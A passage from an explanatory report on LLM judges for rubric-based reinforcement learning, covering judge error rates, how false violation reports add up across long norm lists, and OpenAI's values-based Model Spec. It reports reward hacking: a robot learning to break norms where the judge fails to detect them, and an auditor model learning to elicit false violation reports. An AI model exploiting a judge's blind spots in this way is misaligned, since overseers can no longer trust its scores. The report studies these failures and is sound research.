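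*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to set the weights of rubric items. Some rubrics state a weight for each item, and others only sort items into "hard" and "soft" and give each type a fixed weight. The second option leaves the developer with only two numbers to set, however long the list is, but it treats all hard items as equally important. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use software safely, groups its items into a few dimensions and sets the dimensions' weights through an ablation study, which compares the results of different settings. The researchers were again searching for weights by experiment, but they had far fewer weights to find than there were items.

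### How often judges are wrong

All of these methods depend on correct verdicts. Recent measurements vary a great deal, both between judges and between norms.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted faults into records of AI agents doing clinical work. A majority vote of language models caught 87% of the faults, a rule-based checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

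*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on four policies for a flight-booking assistant and compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators. The judge reported violations in 77% of cases and the humans in 20%. The judge was consistent but inaccurate, giving the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked the same question again.

Judges can also report violations that did not occur. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise replies that conflict with human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 36 rules on each of 11 applications and wrongly flagged some of them. The researchers considered this better than overlooking violations because people would review the flags. During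 reinforcement learning, nobody reviews the flags, so each false one penalises the agent.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) also reports its results by type of norm. The table shows these results alongside those of Mishra and colleagues.

| Study | Norm | Share of reported violations that were real | Share of real violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Get confirmation before changing a booking | 0% | – |
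| | Suggest a return flight | 12% | – |
| | Don't reveal internal pricing | 18% | – |
| | Mention upgrades | 65% | – |
| | All four | 24% | 90% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Confidentiality | 39% | 98% |
| | Authorisation | 68% | 86% |

The 0% is less bad than it looks, because the assistant almost never changed a booking and so there were few real violations to find. But confirmation is one of the assistant's most important policies, and an agent trained on these verdicts would be penalized for breaking it even if it never did.

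A judge may also apply the wrong norm. *CompliBench* (2026) examined GPT-5's mistakes in checking customer-service conversations. The most common was confusing guidelines with similar scopes, which accounted for 57% of its errors when the agent had complied and 70% when the agent hadn't. Longer lists of norms probably contain more that are easy to confuse.

Older results show how an average can hide such differences. In *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*, He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on ten household norms, using 80 short stories about a family. It was right 86% of the time, with 90% accuracy on prohibitions and 82.5% on obligations. It was always right about the norm against entering an occupied bathroom, but only 62.5% of the time about the norm for keeping fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator. It also missed 51% of the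 violations that people identified. The overall figure was high because in most cases the norm wasn't broken, and GPT-4 was wrong about only 4% of those cases.

### How small errors add up

An error rate that is acceptable for one norm can be too high for a long list. If GPT-4's errors on the ten household norms had been independent, its chance of judging all ten correctly for a story would have been the product of its ten accuracies, or about 20%. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) makes the same point about deciding whether code or a judge should check each part of a rule, since the chance of getting every decision right falls geometrically with the number of parts. The paper also cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations.

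Suppose a judge checks the delivery robot once per trip for each norm, and wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time. Each report deducts 20 points. The table shows what happens to a robot that breaks no norms, assuming the errors are independent.

| Norms | Chance of no false report | Average false reports per trip | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 2 |
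| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 20 |
| 300 | 5% | 3 | 60 |

A false report lowers the robot's reward just as an unavoidable violation does. With 300 norms, the penalties from false reports cancel nearly all of the 63.0 points that a lawful trip is worth, so the robot has almost no incentive to leave its depot.

If the errors tend to fall on the same trips, a trip is more likely to have no false reports, but the average loss is the same. The reports also become less informative, because a robot that breaks one of the 300 norms receives about three false reports along with the real one, so only about one report in four is correct.

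Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote removes random errors but not consistent ones, such as those of the flight-booking judge. *RAR^2* (2026) tries to separate the variation in each rubric item's scores into stable differences between replies and noise in the judging. This can show which items a judge scores unreliably, but not which ones it scores reliably and wrongly.

### Training against a fallible judge

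Missed violations weaken a penalty. If a judge misses 51% of violations at random, as GPT-4 did with the household norms, a penalty of 20 for crossing on red takes 9.8 points from the robot on average. Crossing gains the robot 14.4 points before the penalty, so it still crosses. A penalty above 29.4 would stop it from crossing on red.

If the judge's misses follow a pattern, the robot can learn to exploit it however large the penalty is, as it could with a faulty labelling function. For example, if the judge never detects a violation when the robot enters the road diagonally, the robot will learn to enter diagonally. This differs from norm avoidance because the robot breaks the norm undetected. Overall accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to this risk, because training changes which cases the judge has to evaluate.

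Mishra and colleagues observed such a change in an auditor, a model trained to talk to the flight-booking assistant as a customer would and rewarded when the assistant breaks a policy. During training with one algorithm, the number of bookings that the judge reported as changed without confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A coded check of the assistant's actions supported none of these reports. The auditor had become better at producing conversations in which the judge wrongly reported violations. No such rise occurred with a second algorithm, which used the order of the scores but not their size.

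The auditor was rewarded for false reports, and an agent trained to obey norms would likewise be rewarded for violations the judge missed. In both cases, optimisation pushes behaviour towards the judge's errors. The researchers could see this in the auditor only because they had a coded check for the same policy. When they later rescored all 20 policies with code, the share for which their best auditors had found a violation fell from 60% to 55%.

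Code also misses some faults. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a program with eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of two others, with no false alarms. An added rule caught all 50 faults of one missed type, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the program had passed. Combining code with judges, as the clinical study did, covers more faults than either alone. *RUBAS* checks every item but one with code. The developer must then write violation conditions by hand again for every norm that code can check.

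### Five values instead of detailed guidance

One response to the growth of rulebooks is to write fewer detailed rules and rely on the model's judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier update, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, described a version meant to be "comprehensive", covering all the reasons for refusing a request and giving default guidance on style and formatting.

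In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a default to follow relevant social norms. A single instruction like this replaces a list of norms that nobody could finish writing, provided that the model knows the norms and recognises when they apply.

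The change is limited, because the Model Spec keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command that settles which instructions take priority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. The Model Spec is a statement of intent, so it is not evidence that models trained on values follow norms better than models trained on rules.

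Other people can check explicit rules, an advantage that better judgment doesn't replace. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework that people can understand and help shape. If a rule requires confirmation before a booking changes, an auditor can look for the confirmation in the record, and two auditors will nearly always agree. The two annotators of the flight-booking policies disagreed on one case out of 208. A developer can also change one rule and test that change alone.

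A value such as care is harder to audit because two people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply shows it. To measure whether a model shows care, a developer has to decide which behaviour counts as a failure and write this down for the judge as a rubric. Each item in the rubric needs a condition and a weight, which the developer also has to choose.
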